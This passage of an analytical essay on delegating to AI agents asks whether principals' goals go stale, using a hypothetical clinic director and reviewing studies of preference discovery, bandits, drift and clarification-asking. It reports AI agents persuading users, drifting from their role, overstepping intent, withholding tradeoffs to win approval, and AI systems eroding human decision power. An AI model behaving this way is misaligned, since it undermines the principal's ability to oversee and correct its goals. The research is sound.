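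Sudore and Fried proposed their steps and left it to later research to find out whether the steps lead to better decisions. Fifteen years later, Murali and colleagues also recommended preparing people to decide in the moment, reasoning that even repeated planning discussions may not keep up with patients' changing wishes.

### An AI agent as the surrogate

Some people have nobody to appoint. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, to train an AI agent to speak for them. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed. Participants told it which daily activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. In each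 one, they decided whether they would want resuscitation and then saw what the agent recommended.

They agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 87 percent. But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds after reading its reasons. It matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or 75 percent. That is close to the usual figure for spouses and children, though the scenarios were different and the comparison is rough. The nine reversals could mean that the agent had understood these people better than they understood themselves, or that it was persuasive. The workshops provided no way to tell which, and if the agent counts agreement as success, it has no reason to find out.

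Nine of the 15 participants revised their stated preferences during the study. Their goals of care and the pain and cost they would accept changed more than the activities they valued, which hardly changed. Similarly, prices were less settled than rankings in the noise experiments. One participant cut both tradeoff ratings from five to one after a scenario about a long stay in a nursing home, and said that the agent had been "training me". The participants were responding to invented cases, which is further evidence that people can revise their goals without facing the real situation.

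Participants disagreed about how much to delegate. Many were happy for the agent to draw out their preferences, rehearse hard situations with them or help start a conversation with an elderly parent. Some would have let it defend their wishes against relatives. One woman preferred it to a doctor, who she thought would have to attempt resuscitation, and to relatives "that want you to live no matter what". Others wanted a person to witness the process or take final responsibility. One trusted only doctors, and another said families would still want a say, for the sake of closure. A man whose mother had asked for a quiet death said he panicked in her last hours and told the doctor the wrong thing. An agent wouldn't have panicked, but it might have followed a wish she no longer had.

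### How far the comparison goes

Living wills test instructions written in advance more harshly than most delegation does. The writer of a living will has usually never had the illness and can't correct the instruction once it takes effect. The clinic director has known hip patients for years, and she can change her instruction the day after her agents do something she dislikes. Her agents also make similar bookings every week, so somebody can examine the cases a bad rule produces. The failures of living wills therefore don't show that her instruction will fail.

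But she has to notice that it needs changing. Fagerlin and Schneider report that people have trouble recognising that their views have shifted, which makes them less likely to amend a living will while they still can. The director could likewise forget that she ever thought differently about twelve-week waits, and leave the old rule in place. If she returned to the same questions over time, as Sudore and Fried recommend for patients, she could compare her answers.

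The evidence on adaptation applies to her differently because she is setting priorities for other people's illnesses. She may be as wrong about life with a bad hip as healthy people are about life with a disability, and seeing more bookings wouldn't correct her. The patients know more about that than she does. The question about leeway applies to her directly. Her agents should always follow "Never give one patient's results to another", but they could set aside "Fill every cancelled slot within the hour" when it would send a frail patient home after dark. If she doesn't tell them which rules they may bend, they will have to guess.

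## Do goals go stale when the principal meets no new cases?

Whether the clinic director notices that her instruction needs correcting depends partly on how people learn about options they aren't using. Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of learning with imaginary fruit and slot machines.

### Stopping before everything has been tried

Plott thought that people discover their preferences through experience. *Preference Discovery* reports an experiment on how fully they do so. Over 10 or 20 rounds, 646 people recruited online spent a small budget on imaginary fruit. Each of the ten fruits was worth a fixed number of points between 50 and 80, and only some were on sale in any round. Bread was always on sale and worth 65 points. Players began with a rough guess at each fruit's value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points, or by up to 49 in a harder version. Buying one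 unit of a fruit revealed its true value, and players could exchange their points for money.

Trying a new fruit could benefit players in every later round, but it meant giving up something they already knew was good. Of the 299 people who played 20 rounds, only 50.2 percent had tried everything by the end, and 74.9 percent tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Lack of opportunity explains little of this, because even the rarer fruits had a one-in-four chance of being on sale in each round. Only 57.9 percent had tried all the fruits that were better than bread.

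By the last round, players' guesses about the fruits they still hadn't tried were about 15 points too low on average, though players hadn't become gloomier about any particular fruit. A player who overrates a fruit buys it and learns the truth, but a player who underrates it leaves it alone and never corrects the guess, so the guesses that remain are mostly too low.

These people's choices had become stable partly because they had stopped looking, though anyone who watched only the last few rounds would have thought they knew their own tastes. Similarly, a director who hasn't changed her instruction for two years may have found the right one, or may have stopped considering others. The loss from stopping too soon can be small. In round 20, players earned 95.4 percent of the most they could have earned, and some of the shortfall was probably carelessness, since in about a fifth of all choices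 people bought something they knew to be worth less than another item on sale.

The experimenters assigned the values so that everyone would start equally ignorant and nobody's feelings about real pears would interfere. The experiment thus assumes that people have preferences to discover and tests how long they keep looking. It doesn't test whether the director already has a preference about hips and tumours. The values also never changed, so the experiment shows that preferences can stay incomplete but doesn't show that they go stale. If a fruit could get better between rounds, players who had tried it once and dropped it would miss the improvement, even if they had tried every fruit.

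These people also made every decision themselves and still didn't find out what they liked. A director who handled all the bookings personally could also fail to find out, by always applying the same rule. This is a problem for the objection to governing by goals, because it suggests that seeing many decisions teaches people little about untried options.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) argue in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that people will never learn some of their tastes, because trying something new means giving up something else. People are less likely to learn whether they like an item if they are impatient, cautious, poor or short-lived, or if the item is rare, expensive, sold only in large quantities or unappealing at first sight. Their choices eventually settle, though not necessarily on what they would like best.

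Many of a principal's options are hard to learn about. The director, for example, can't open a second site for a week to see whether she likes it. According to *Preference Discovery*, learning is especially difficult when people can't judge a thing's value even after getting it, as with donations to charity. The director has a similar problem when she pays to shorten strangers' waits, because she won't know how much it helped them unless somebody tells her.

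### A robot that sees only requests

The players in the fruit experiment did their own shopping. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied what happens when somebody else does it. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, called arms, that pay out at different and unknown rates. In the assistive version, a human plays through a robot, and each round *t* has three steps:

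1. The human asks for an arm, h<sub>t</sub>, knowing which arms the robot has pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot pulls an arm, a<sub>t</sub>, which may differ from the one the human asked for. It knows all the earlier requests and pulls, but it never sees a payoff.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid, r<sub>t</sub>.

The human is the principal and the robot is the agent. They want to keep their regret low, which is the total they lose by not always pulling the best arm:

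R(t) = Σ (μ* − μ<sub>a</sub>)

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, μ<sub>a</sub> is the average payoff of the arm the robot pulled, and the sum runs over all rounds up to *t*. A team is consistent if R(t)/t goes to zero, which means that in the long run it loses almost nothing per round. Write H for the human's way of asking, A for the robot's way of choosing and A∘H for the team. Chan and colleagues prove, among other things:

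- **Proposition 2.** If H asks most often for the arm with the best average so far, there is an A that makes A∘H consistent. The robot reserves some rounds for trying each arm. These rounds never run out, but they become so rare that their share of all rounds falls to zero. The rest of the time, the robot pulls whichever arm the human has asked for most often.
- **Proposition 4.** If H always asks for the arm that has done best so far, and A always pulls the arm that H has asked for most often, there are bandits in which A∘H is inconsistent. The team goes on losing something every round.
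- **Proposition 5.** Suppose that arms pay either 0 or 1, and that H asks for the same arm again after a 1 and switches at random after a 0. Then there is an A with which A∘H achieves R*, the lowest regret possible for a player who sees every payoff.

The human in Proposition 5 would do badly alone, because they drop even the best arm after a single failure, but they are easy to help. If they ask again for the arm the robot has just pulled, that arm must have given a reward, so the robot can infer r<sub>t−1</sub> from a<sub>t−1</sub> and h<sub>t</sub>. A principal whose reactions are easy to read can therefore do better with an agent than a wiser principal whose reactions reveal little.

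A team can get stuck with a worse rule after one bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the director's usual booking rule yields a reward of 0.5 every week, while a new rule yields 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.7. She tries the new rule once. With probability 0.3 it yields 0, in which case its observed average is 0 and she goes back to the usual rule. If the robot uses whichever rule she has requested most often, and breaks ties by her latest request, it uses the usual rule from then on. Nobody tries the new rule again, so its observed average stays at 0 and she never learns that it is better. The team loses an average of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a week.

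Now suppose the robot occasionally uses the new rule anyway. The rule starts with one more failure than successes, and the director will prefer it once its successes outnumber its failures. This takes five more tries on average, because successes minus failures must rise by two and each try raises that difference by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. She then begins asking for the new rule, and in time the robot follows her.

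This works only if the director sees the results. If she doesn't, her estimate of the new rule's average stays at 0 and her requests never change. The robot learns nothing either, however often it tries the rule, because her requests are its only evidence. This supports the weak version of the objection, that seeing decisions helps. But she has to see how things turn out under a rule she wouldn't have chosen. She could read a thousand bookings made under her usual rule and learn nothing about the new one.

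The robot in Proposition 2 can try things less and less often because the payoffs never change. If the new rule could become better or worse over the years, those changes would go unnoticed for longer and longer. To keep her goal from going stale, the robot would have to keep experimenting at a steady rate, and the patients would be worse off when an experiment went badly.

Chan and colleagues also trained robots to help simulated humans choose among four arms over 50 rounds. One of these humans usually asked for the arm that had done best so far and occasionally for a random one. A robot trained to help someone who learns this way raised that human's total payoff by 2.13. A robot trained to help someone who already knows the best arm and only occasionally makes a mistake lowered it by 3.95. An agent that treats a principal's requests as settled preferences can therefore leave the principal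 worse off than having no agent.

In a variant where the robot could either act or let the human act, the robot learned to try all the arms first so that the human could see their rewards, then watch what the human chose, and then take over. This suggests that a principal might need to see most of the cases early on, at least while nothing changes.

All the humans in this research were simple computer programs, and Chan and colleagues say real people may learn differently. In their bandit, pulling an arm in one round also doesn't affect the next, whereas a patient the clinic's agents pass over this week is still waiting next week. And the robot can't ask the human anything, while a booking agent could ask the director whether she wants to try the new rule again.

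### When the wording stays the same

The clinic has a chain of agents where the bandit has one robot, and every agent in the chain fills gaps in the director's instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple formula for what gets lost. If each handover preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after *k* handovers is

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>

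If each handover loses 3 percent of the intent (ε = 0.03), a chain of five agents loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten loses about 26 percent. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody measured the 3 percent. The formula also assumes that every handover loses the same share and that no agent corrects an earlier agent's mistake. It is still useful for showing how small misreadings can add up.

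The loss in this formula is there from the first day. The effective goal moves over time only if something in the chain changes, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how that can happen. Agents alter goals and permissions as they pass work along, and their memories, skills and priorities change as they adapt. The agent that phones patients might learn that retired people are more likely to pick up in the afternoon. It can then fill cancelled slots faster by calling them first, and after a few months the clinic favours retired people. Every agent's instructions still begin with "Shorten waiting times without lowering the quality of care", so the director won't find the problem by rereading her goal.

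In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases in which AI agents had failed the people using or encountering them. They classed 56 as drift over time, away from the agent's intended role or from what the user currently wanted. In some cases, an agent kept using a permission after the circumstances in which the user had granted it no longer applied.

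We can't tell from these 56 cases how common drift is, because incidents get into the databases by causing public harm or controversy, and a stale goal that nobody notices causes neither. The cases also include both agents that changed and users who changed. The databases can't show whether people who look at more decisions experience less drift, because incident reports rarely give a consistent record of what users had to approve or how much the agent did in the background.

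Even a director who updates her goal may not change what her agents do. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), agents did worse when a simulated user revised a request partway through than when the user stated the final version cleanly. Conversation length explains only part of the drop, because performance fell much less in a comparison with the same number of turns. The agents often dropped a goal correctly when the user withdrew it, but in tasks that involved calling software functions, a common mistake was to put the user's new value in the wrong place. If the director cut the longest acceptable wait for hip patients from twelve weeks to eight, an agent making this mistake might apply the new limit to skin patients.

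It's also hard to tell whether an agent has drifted or adapted sensibly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats this as an open problem. It contrasts an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence, which commanders would want, with one that pursues a misreading of what they intended. Researchers have proposed several measures of drift, but none is standard. The director would face the same difficulty with the phone calls, since it is reasonable to call people when they are at home.

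*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) would imply that she is losing control even though every agent obeys her. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Setting goals includes changing them when circumstances or desires change, so someone who can no longer do that has lost some control. The paper also describes several ways people fail to notice what is going on, such as relying on measurements that are too coarse or arrive too late. A monthly average of waiting times has both faults, and it could improve while the clinic neglected everyone who works in the afternoon.

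Chin and colleagues add that goals have levels, and that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. The director's wish to treat patients fairly may last her whole career, but "fill every cancelled slot within the hour" may be a bad rule by next month. Low-level goals like this one are the most likely to go stale, and in a delegation chain the agents often write them.

### Losing options and losing votes

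Some researchers think that obedient agents could wear away people's control altogether. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, consider AI systems that choose whatever they expect a person to rate most highly, given what the person currently intends. By agency they mean having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

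1. People's intentions depend on their surroundings, which include the AI systems they use.
2. A system can earn approval by serving people's intentions, or by making those intentions simpler and easier to satisfy.
3. Simplifying them will often be easier than solving hard problems.
4. People can feel in control when they aren't, so they won't reliably object.
5. So people's options will shrink unless designers protect them as a separate objective.

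Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with simulations. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally good in the long run, while outside influences randomly raise or lower the value of each action. Without an AI system, the person goes on using all four. An AI system then starts recommending whichever action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation makes that action slightly more valuable to the person. This effect is only 1/200 as strong as a random influence, but the random influences partly cancel out, while 10,000 recommendations of the same action add up to the equivalent of 50 random influences in its favor. By the end of the 10,000 steps, the person chooses almost only that action.

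The person also earned more than they had without the AI system. A satisfaction survey would have shown no problem, much as Schrage predicts for people who use agents to skip deliberation.

This outcome depends heavily on what Mitelut and colleagues built into the simulation. Every recommendation changes what the simulated person values, and that person never gets bored or talks to a friend with different preferences. When the system knew only the person's original values, it still narrowed their choices, but by less. When the simulation put a hard limit on how far the system could shift an action's value, the person kept their options. So the simulation shows that weak, steady influence could have a large effect, but not that real systems influence people in this way.

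The simulated person also makes every choice, so the harm comes from the system's recommendations and not from seeing too few decisions. The simulation suggests that asking principals whether they still agree with their goals may not be a good test of whether those goals are stale. An agent could keep an old goal from looking stale by persuading the principal to go on wanting it.

One reader of an online summary of the paper, also titled *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, objected that people typically value having good options, so an AI system that had learned human values would protect those options anyway. The post's author broadly agreed, but replied that agency needs special priority because human values are flexible and a system that predicts people well could wear those values down. The reader's objection works for a system that has learned everything people care about,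 but the clinic's agents have only one sentence from the director, which doesn't mention her options.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

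Suppose the clinic has a board of three people who decide by majority. Any two members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three such coalitions, all human. If an AI system takes one seat, it belongs to two of the three coalitions, but the two people can still outvote it. If AI systems take two seats, they can decide everything without the remaining person. Moon and Boudreaux call this process AI enfranchisement. People can also lose power because an organisation removes them from its decisions, or because AI systems choose which options reach them (agenda control). The process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything.

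Agenda control is the most relevant of these to the director. She may approve every change to the booking rules herself, but if her agents bring her only three proposals, she won't know to want a fourth that they left out.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux says people might not be able to reverse such a loss because the AI systems would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems might cost too much. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how much authority the systems have. But he calls the end state hypothetical, and measuring how close a group is to it wouldn't establish that groups are heading there.

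We also can't tell from the model whether anyone's goals are stale. Social choice theory usually takes people's preferences as given and studies how a group combines them. The director could belong to every decisive coalition in the clinic and still be using an instruction that she would drop if she saw its effects.

Boudreaux says his own agency has in some ways grown, because he can now build apps and simulations that he couldn't build before. People in the fruit experiment stopped trying fruits because trying them had a downside, and an AI system that makes ideas easier to test might lead people to test more of them. For example, the director's agents could simulate a month of Saturday appointments in an afternoon. Boudreaux also writes down his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

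### What principals hear anyway

The fruit buyers and the human in the bandit could learn about an option only by getting it. The director can also read reviews or ask a neighbour, so she would probably know more than these models imply, even if she never looked at a booking.

Some of what she hears concerns the rule she already uses. Monthly figures show her how long patients waited, and patients who have waited too long complain. She can learn from this that something is wrong, which may be enough to make her reconsider. But she learns little about whether another rule would be better, and she gets no complaints from people who don't know they missed out, such as those who were at work when slots opened up and the agents called someone else.

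News from outside can fill some of these gaps. If a colleague at another clinic has tried a different rule, the director can learn from the results without risking her own patients. Events in her own life may also change what she cares about, as a relative's death seemed to do for some of the older people in Granada. If her father waits four months for a new hip, she may think differently about twelve-week waits without looking at any bookings.

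*Preference Discovery* raises the possibility that people can learn some of their tastes by imagining an experience, though its experiment didn't test this. Baron and Leshner's participants did something similar when they gave up absolute values after thinking of exceptions.

If urgent referrals have doubled since she wrote her instruction, an agent could also report this and ask whether she still wants the same priorities. This would be easier if she had written down her assumptions at the time, such as the usual number of urgent referrals. An agent would find it harder to notice that she has changed, since the reasons may have nothing to do with the clinic. It might also learn to keep quiet if its designers rewarded it for her approval and she disliked being interrupted. In a chain of agents, the one that speaks to patients is probably the one that notices a problem, and every agent above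 it has to pass the message on.

Most principals who govern by goals do meet tradeoffs elsewhere. It is much more plausible that they don't hear about some of the tradeoffs their agents make than that they meet none at all. This applies most clearly when the people who lose out don't know it and nobody else has tried the alternative.

### The missing evidence

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether people's goals go stale when they delegate to AI agents for months or years. To find out, researchers would have to compare principals who see few of their agents' decisions with similar principals who see more.

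Existing long-term studies don't test whether goals go stale when people delegate. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) review research on prolonged use of AI systems. The controlled studies they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence in people who talked to chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues argue that safety research mostly examines a single moment and should take account of how people's preferences change. They also cite work suggesting that conversations with AI systems can shift people's goals, but talking to a chatbot is very different from leaving an agent to run a clinic's bookings.

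Research on delegation has mostly asked people to imagine it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how far they would involve AI agents in hypothetical situations. It says their answers may change once they experience an agent's mistakes and benefits, and calls for longer studies of whether people keep the same limits on an agent's authority. The objection applies here too, because people may not know how much they want to delegate until they have tried it.

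A study of the clinic could distinguish a change in the director from a change in her agents or patients. Researchers could ask her to judge some bookings in January, then a year later ask her to judge the same bookings mixed with new ones, with the dates hidden. If she rejected old bookings that she had once accepted, and did so more often than she contradicts herself within a month, then she would have changed. If she still accepted the old bookings but rejected many of the new ones, the change would more likely be in her agents or the patients they now serve.

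## What must a principal see, and what can stand in for it?

The clinic director may have only an hour a week to check whether her instruction still matches what she wants. She could spend it at the booking desk, among patients or reading the log. The best choice depends on what each kind of observation teaches people about their aims, and on whether something quicker would teach them as much.

### Deciding without learning the result

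The director makes real decisions during an afternoon at the booking desk, but she won't find out how most of them turn out. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) tested how practice affects people in that position, and published every choice in *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)*. In each of 15 rounds, 52 people chose twice between a safer and a riskier bet, once at the original odds and once with both chances of winning reduced by the same proportion. Choosing the safer bet in one version and the riskier bet in the other is inconsistent in the same sense as in Ellis and Huang's lotteries. Only half of the participants saw how their bets turned out.

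Participants who saw results were inconsistent in 51 percent of the first three rounds and 23 percent of the last three. Among those who saw no results, the rate rose from 58 to 73 percent. Two people in this second group gave the same inconsistent pair of answers all 15 times, so people can answer the same way every time and still violate the standard theory of choice under risk.

Seeing results may not have taught people what they wanted. The group with feedback produced 22 more consistent pairs in the last three rounds than in the first three, and in 16 of those 22 the person took the riskier bet both times. A growing appetite for risk would also produce that pattern. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in seven experiments with 540 people, most of whom chose repeatedly between a sure number of points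 and a gamble. People gambled more when they saw results, whether or not the gamble was the better deal, and they picked the better option no more often than before. When participants knew in advance that they would see results, they gambled more from the first choice, before seeing any.

Nasioulas and colleagues attribute this to curiosity when people see only the result of the option they chose, and to fear of regret when they also see the result of the option they rejected. The director could react the same way. If she knows she will hear next month what became of each patient, she may book differently today, and she would learn little about her priorities from the change.

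### Imagining the result

Living with a result takes months, so she might try to imagine it instead. *Affective Forecasting* (2005), by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, reports that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, but overestimate how strongly they will react and for how long.

In *Location, Location, Location*, Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) followed university students assigned to houses by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but a year later those in desirable and undesirable houses were about equally happy. When making their predictions, they had concentrated on the differences between the buildings and given too little weight to things like friendships, which mattered more but varied less from house to house. A director who pictures a patient's twelve weeks of hip pain may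 similarly leave out everything else in those weeks.

Someone else's experience can be a better guide than a description. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Those who learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man predicted better than those who saw his profile and photograph, though most of the women expected the profile to help more. This suggests that people can learn how they will feel about something without living through it. That is useful to the director, because it is her patients who live with her decisions. She could ask ten people whom the agents passed over how the extra weeks went. She would learn about the harm from their answers, but she would still have to decide how much of it a faster tumour appointment justifies.

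### Judging cases when nothing depends on them

By the time she reads Friday's log, the agents have already made the bookings, so nobody loses an appointment because of her verdict. In that way, her verdict is like an answer to a hypothetical question.

People answer such questions differently when something real depends on the answer. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they or others paid. The median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, and in a few comparisons the gap was much larger. At the median rate, a director who says Saturday appointments are worth $1,350 a week to her would pay $1,000. *An Experimental Note on the Allais Paradox and Monetary Incentives* (Burke, Carter and colleagues, 1996) found that people made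 significantly fewer inconsistent choices in real lotteries than in imaginary ones.

A bias of this size is a reason to correct hypothetical answers rather than ignore them. The bias also concerns amounts. In the noise experiments, an arbitrary number clearly changed people's prices but not their rankings. Invented or past cases can probably show the director which considerations she cares about, but not exactly how much of one she would give up for another.

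### Reading a random sample

Suppose the agents make 10,000 bookings a year, and five of them contain a tradeoff that nobody foresaw. If the director reads *n* of *N* bookings at random, her chance of reading at least one of *k* such cases is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)<sup>k</sup>

If she reads 100 bookings, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5 percent. For a 90 percent chance, she would have to read about 3,700. At a minute each, that would take up her weekly hour for more than a year, and she would still have to recognise the case when she reached it.

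Random samples work much better for common problems. If one booking in twenty puts speed ahead of a frail patient's safety, a sample of 100 bookings has less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of them. A chart might reveal some patterns faster, such as retired people getting most of the cancelled slots.

To find rare cases, she needs a way to search where they are likely to be. Suppose a filter picks out 500 unusual bookings, such as those that moved a patient for the second time, and includes four of the five cases. Reading 100 of the 500 would give her a 59 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 5 percent for the same effort without the filter. But whoever designs the filter has to guess what an unforeseen tradeoff will look like. Alternatively, the agents could notice these cases and bring them to her.

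### Waiting for the agent to ask

An agent can ask about a gap only if it notices one. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five recent models from the GPT, DeepSeek and GLM families. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its actions. The 48 tasks came in a complete version and in versions that left something vague or missing. There were 20,160 runs in all.

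| What the instructions omitted | Agent asked for information | Agent finished the task | Agent kept to the intended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| A constraint | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0 percent of runs and kept to the limits in 98.7 percent. The compliance figure for missing constraints is partly a product of the design, since Huang and colleagues scored agents against limits that nobody had told them about. How often the agents asked questions is more informative. An agent with no goal often can't continue, so it has a reason to stop and ask, whereas an agent with a missing constraint can finish the job without the omission getting in its way.

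Most unforeseen tradeoffs at the clinic are like missing constraints, which don't stop an agent from acting. An agent can fill a four o'clock slot with a frail patient who will have to go home after dark. Agents are therefore least likely to ask in the cases where the objection to governing by goals is strongest. Huang and colleagues estimate that if agents had received complete information whenever they asked for any, their success rate would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent on tasks with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2 percent on tasks with a missing constraint.

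Other tests suggest the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises an earlier test in which ten language models asked too few questions, and the shortfall grew as conversations went on. In another test, published in 2025, agents tended to make up missing details rather than ask for them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents harmless but incomplete instructions and found that they consistently went beyond what the user intended.

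Designers can partly control how often an agent asks for information. In the runs with incomplete instructions, agents in one of the four harnesses asked 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in ordinary use, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 percent of a sample of cases where Claude Code stopped, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is one way to bring a tradeoff to the principal. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

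The director's other instructions could also keep her from seeing tradeoffs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With neutral information in memory, the models almost never decided for the user. When the memory recorded that the user liked short answers, one Gemini model named an option without explaining the tradeoff in 38 percent of its answers, and a DeepSeek model did so in 33 percent. The effect was small in some other models. A director who tells her agents to be brief might likewise get the message "Booked the urgent patients first" and never learn that there was a choice.

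Each question takes up some of the director's hour, so more questions aren't always better. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much an agent's performance improves per question it asks. The director could similarly count how many questions led her to change her instruction.

### Showing cases before the work starts

Even a well-timed question doesn't help if the principal can't answer it. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents work with users, includes preferences that users can't state when asked directly and recognise only after the agent shows them relevant information. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) looked for such preferences in 25 people who imagined buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, people could answer a question about what they wanted, ask for examples or ask for an explanation.

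Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so some people may have made one up on the spot. Still, the results suggest that some people already know what they want, some have to see examples, and some need a fact, such as one about wool. The director's questions about hips, tumours and the reliability of a new scanner could differ in the same way.

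*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared asking about preferences with showing concrete plans. In its travel tasks, a simulated user might request restaurants rated at least 3.8 without mentioning that they would accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. Before planning starts, an agent can present a limited number of questions or sample plans to the user and then revise the request.

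With the one missing tradeoff added, the same planner found an acceptable plan in 55 percent of cases, up from 12 percent. Zhang and colleagues scored each revised request out of 100 on how well it admitted plans the user would accept and excluded the rest. With the same model and the same limit on answers, agents that showed plans scored 9.7 points higher than agents that asked questions. With a second model, the difference was 11.2 points. Both differences are large, given that the best of 14 ordinary agent systems scored 14.0.

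This directly supports part of the objection, because concrete options revealed tradeoffs that questions missed. It also counts against the claim that principals must see their agents' actual decisions, since the user saw the plans before the agent had booked anything. The director's agents could show her two ways of filling next week's ten slots and ask which she prefers. Unlike the warnings and category names that helped students recall forgotten aims, this comparison would also show how much of one aim she would give up for another.

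Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks that contained a hidden tradeoff worth finding, so showing plans may help less with an ordinary request. Their simulated users also had fixed preferences, so the experiment can't show whether the plans would have changed what a real person wanted. They checked the simulation against 20 people, who judged plans on behalf of a traveller described to them. A majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios and people split evenly in the other, but individual choices agreed with the simulated user's only 76 percent of the time.

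### Predicting her considered verdict

An agent that knew the director well enough might not need to show her anything. It could predict what she would decide after reading all the files, talking to the patients and thinking for a month, and then act on that prediction. In principle, this would be better than asking her at the end of a tiring day.

*On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a reason to doubt that there is always something to predict. It examines the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value, such as one who knew all the facts and had reflected fully. But a person can be idealised in many ways. One version of the director might meet the hip patients first and another the cancer patients. One might reflect alone and another argue with colleagues. If these versions end up with different values,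 somebody has to decide which of them counts. Her present values may not settle that, and appealing to another idealised self raises the same question again. Carlsmith concludes that a person's idealised values may be underdetermined, and that people may sometimes have to choose what to value without relying on an idealised self.

The experiments on constructed preferences support this worry. When people started from different arbitrary numbers, their prices for a noise hadn't converged after nine rounds, and it is unclear why imagined versions of these people would converge either. But every reasonable version of the director would probably agree about most bookings. An agent could simulate her reflection from several starting points, act where the answers agree, and ask her about the cases where they differ, including some it might otherwise have missed. The method would still fail if every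 simulation made the same mistake about her, and nobody could detect that mistake without seeing some of her real decisions.

### What people look at when they can choose

All of these methods require the director to pay some attention. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure is over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

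The objection depends on why users interrupt. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow or doing too much. Only 5 percent changed the requirements. If that share holds for new and experienced users alike, people interrupt to change what they want in somewhere between one turn in 400 and one in 220. They probably revise their requirements more often than that, because they can also wait for the agent to finish and ask for the change in their next message. Claude itself classified the reasons, and nearly all of the work was software. Still, when people watch an agent work, most of their interruptions seem to be about how it is doing the job.

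*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's own computer. The study used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used the agent. Relative to how often they mentioned each part of the system, users brought up their values disproportionately when discussing the conditions they set for the agent, such as what it cost, what it could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask. They were usually satisfied when describing what the agent delivered, but mostly dissatisfied when describing the work of supervising it. Reddit posts aren't a record of what people reviewed, and people may write more about a surprising bill than about a tradeoff they handled calmly. But if the director resembles these users, she will check her agents' permissions and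 costs more readily than their choices between patients.

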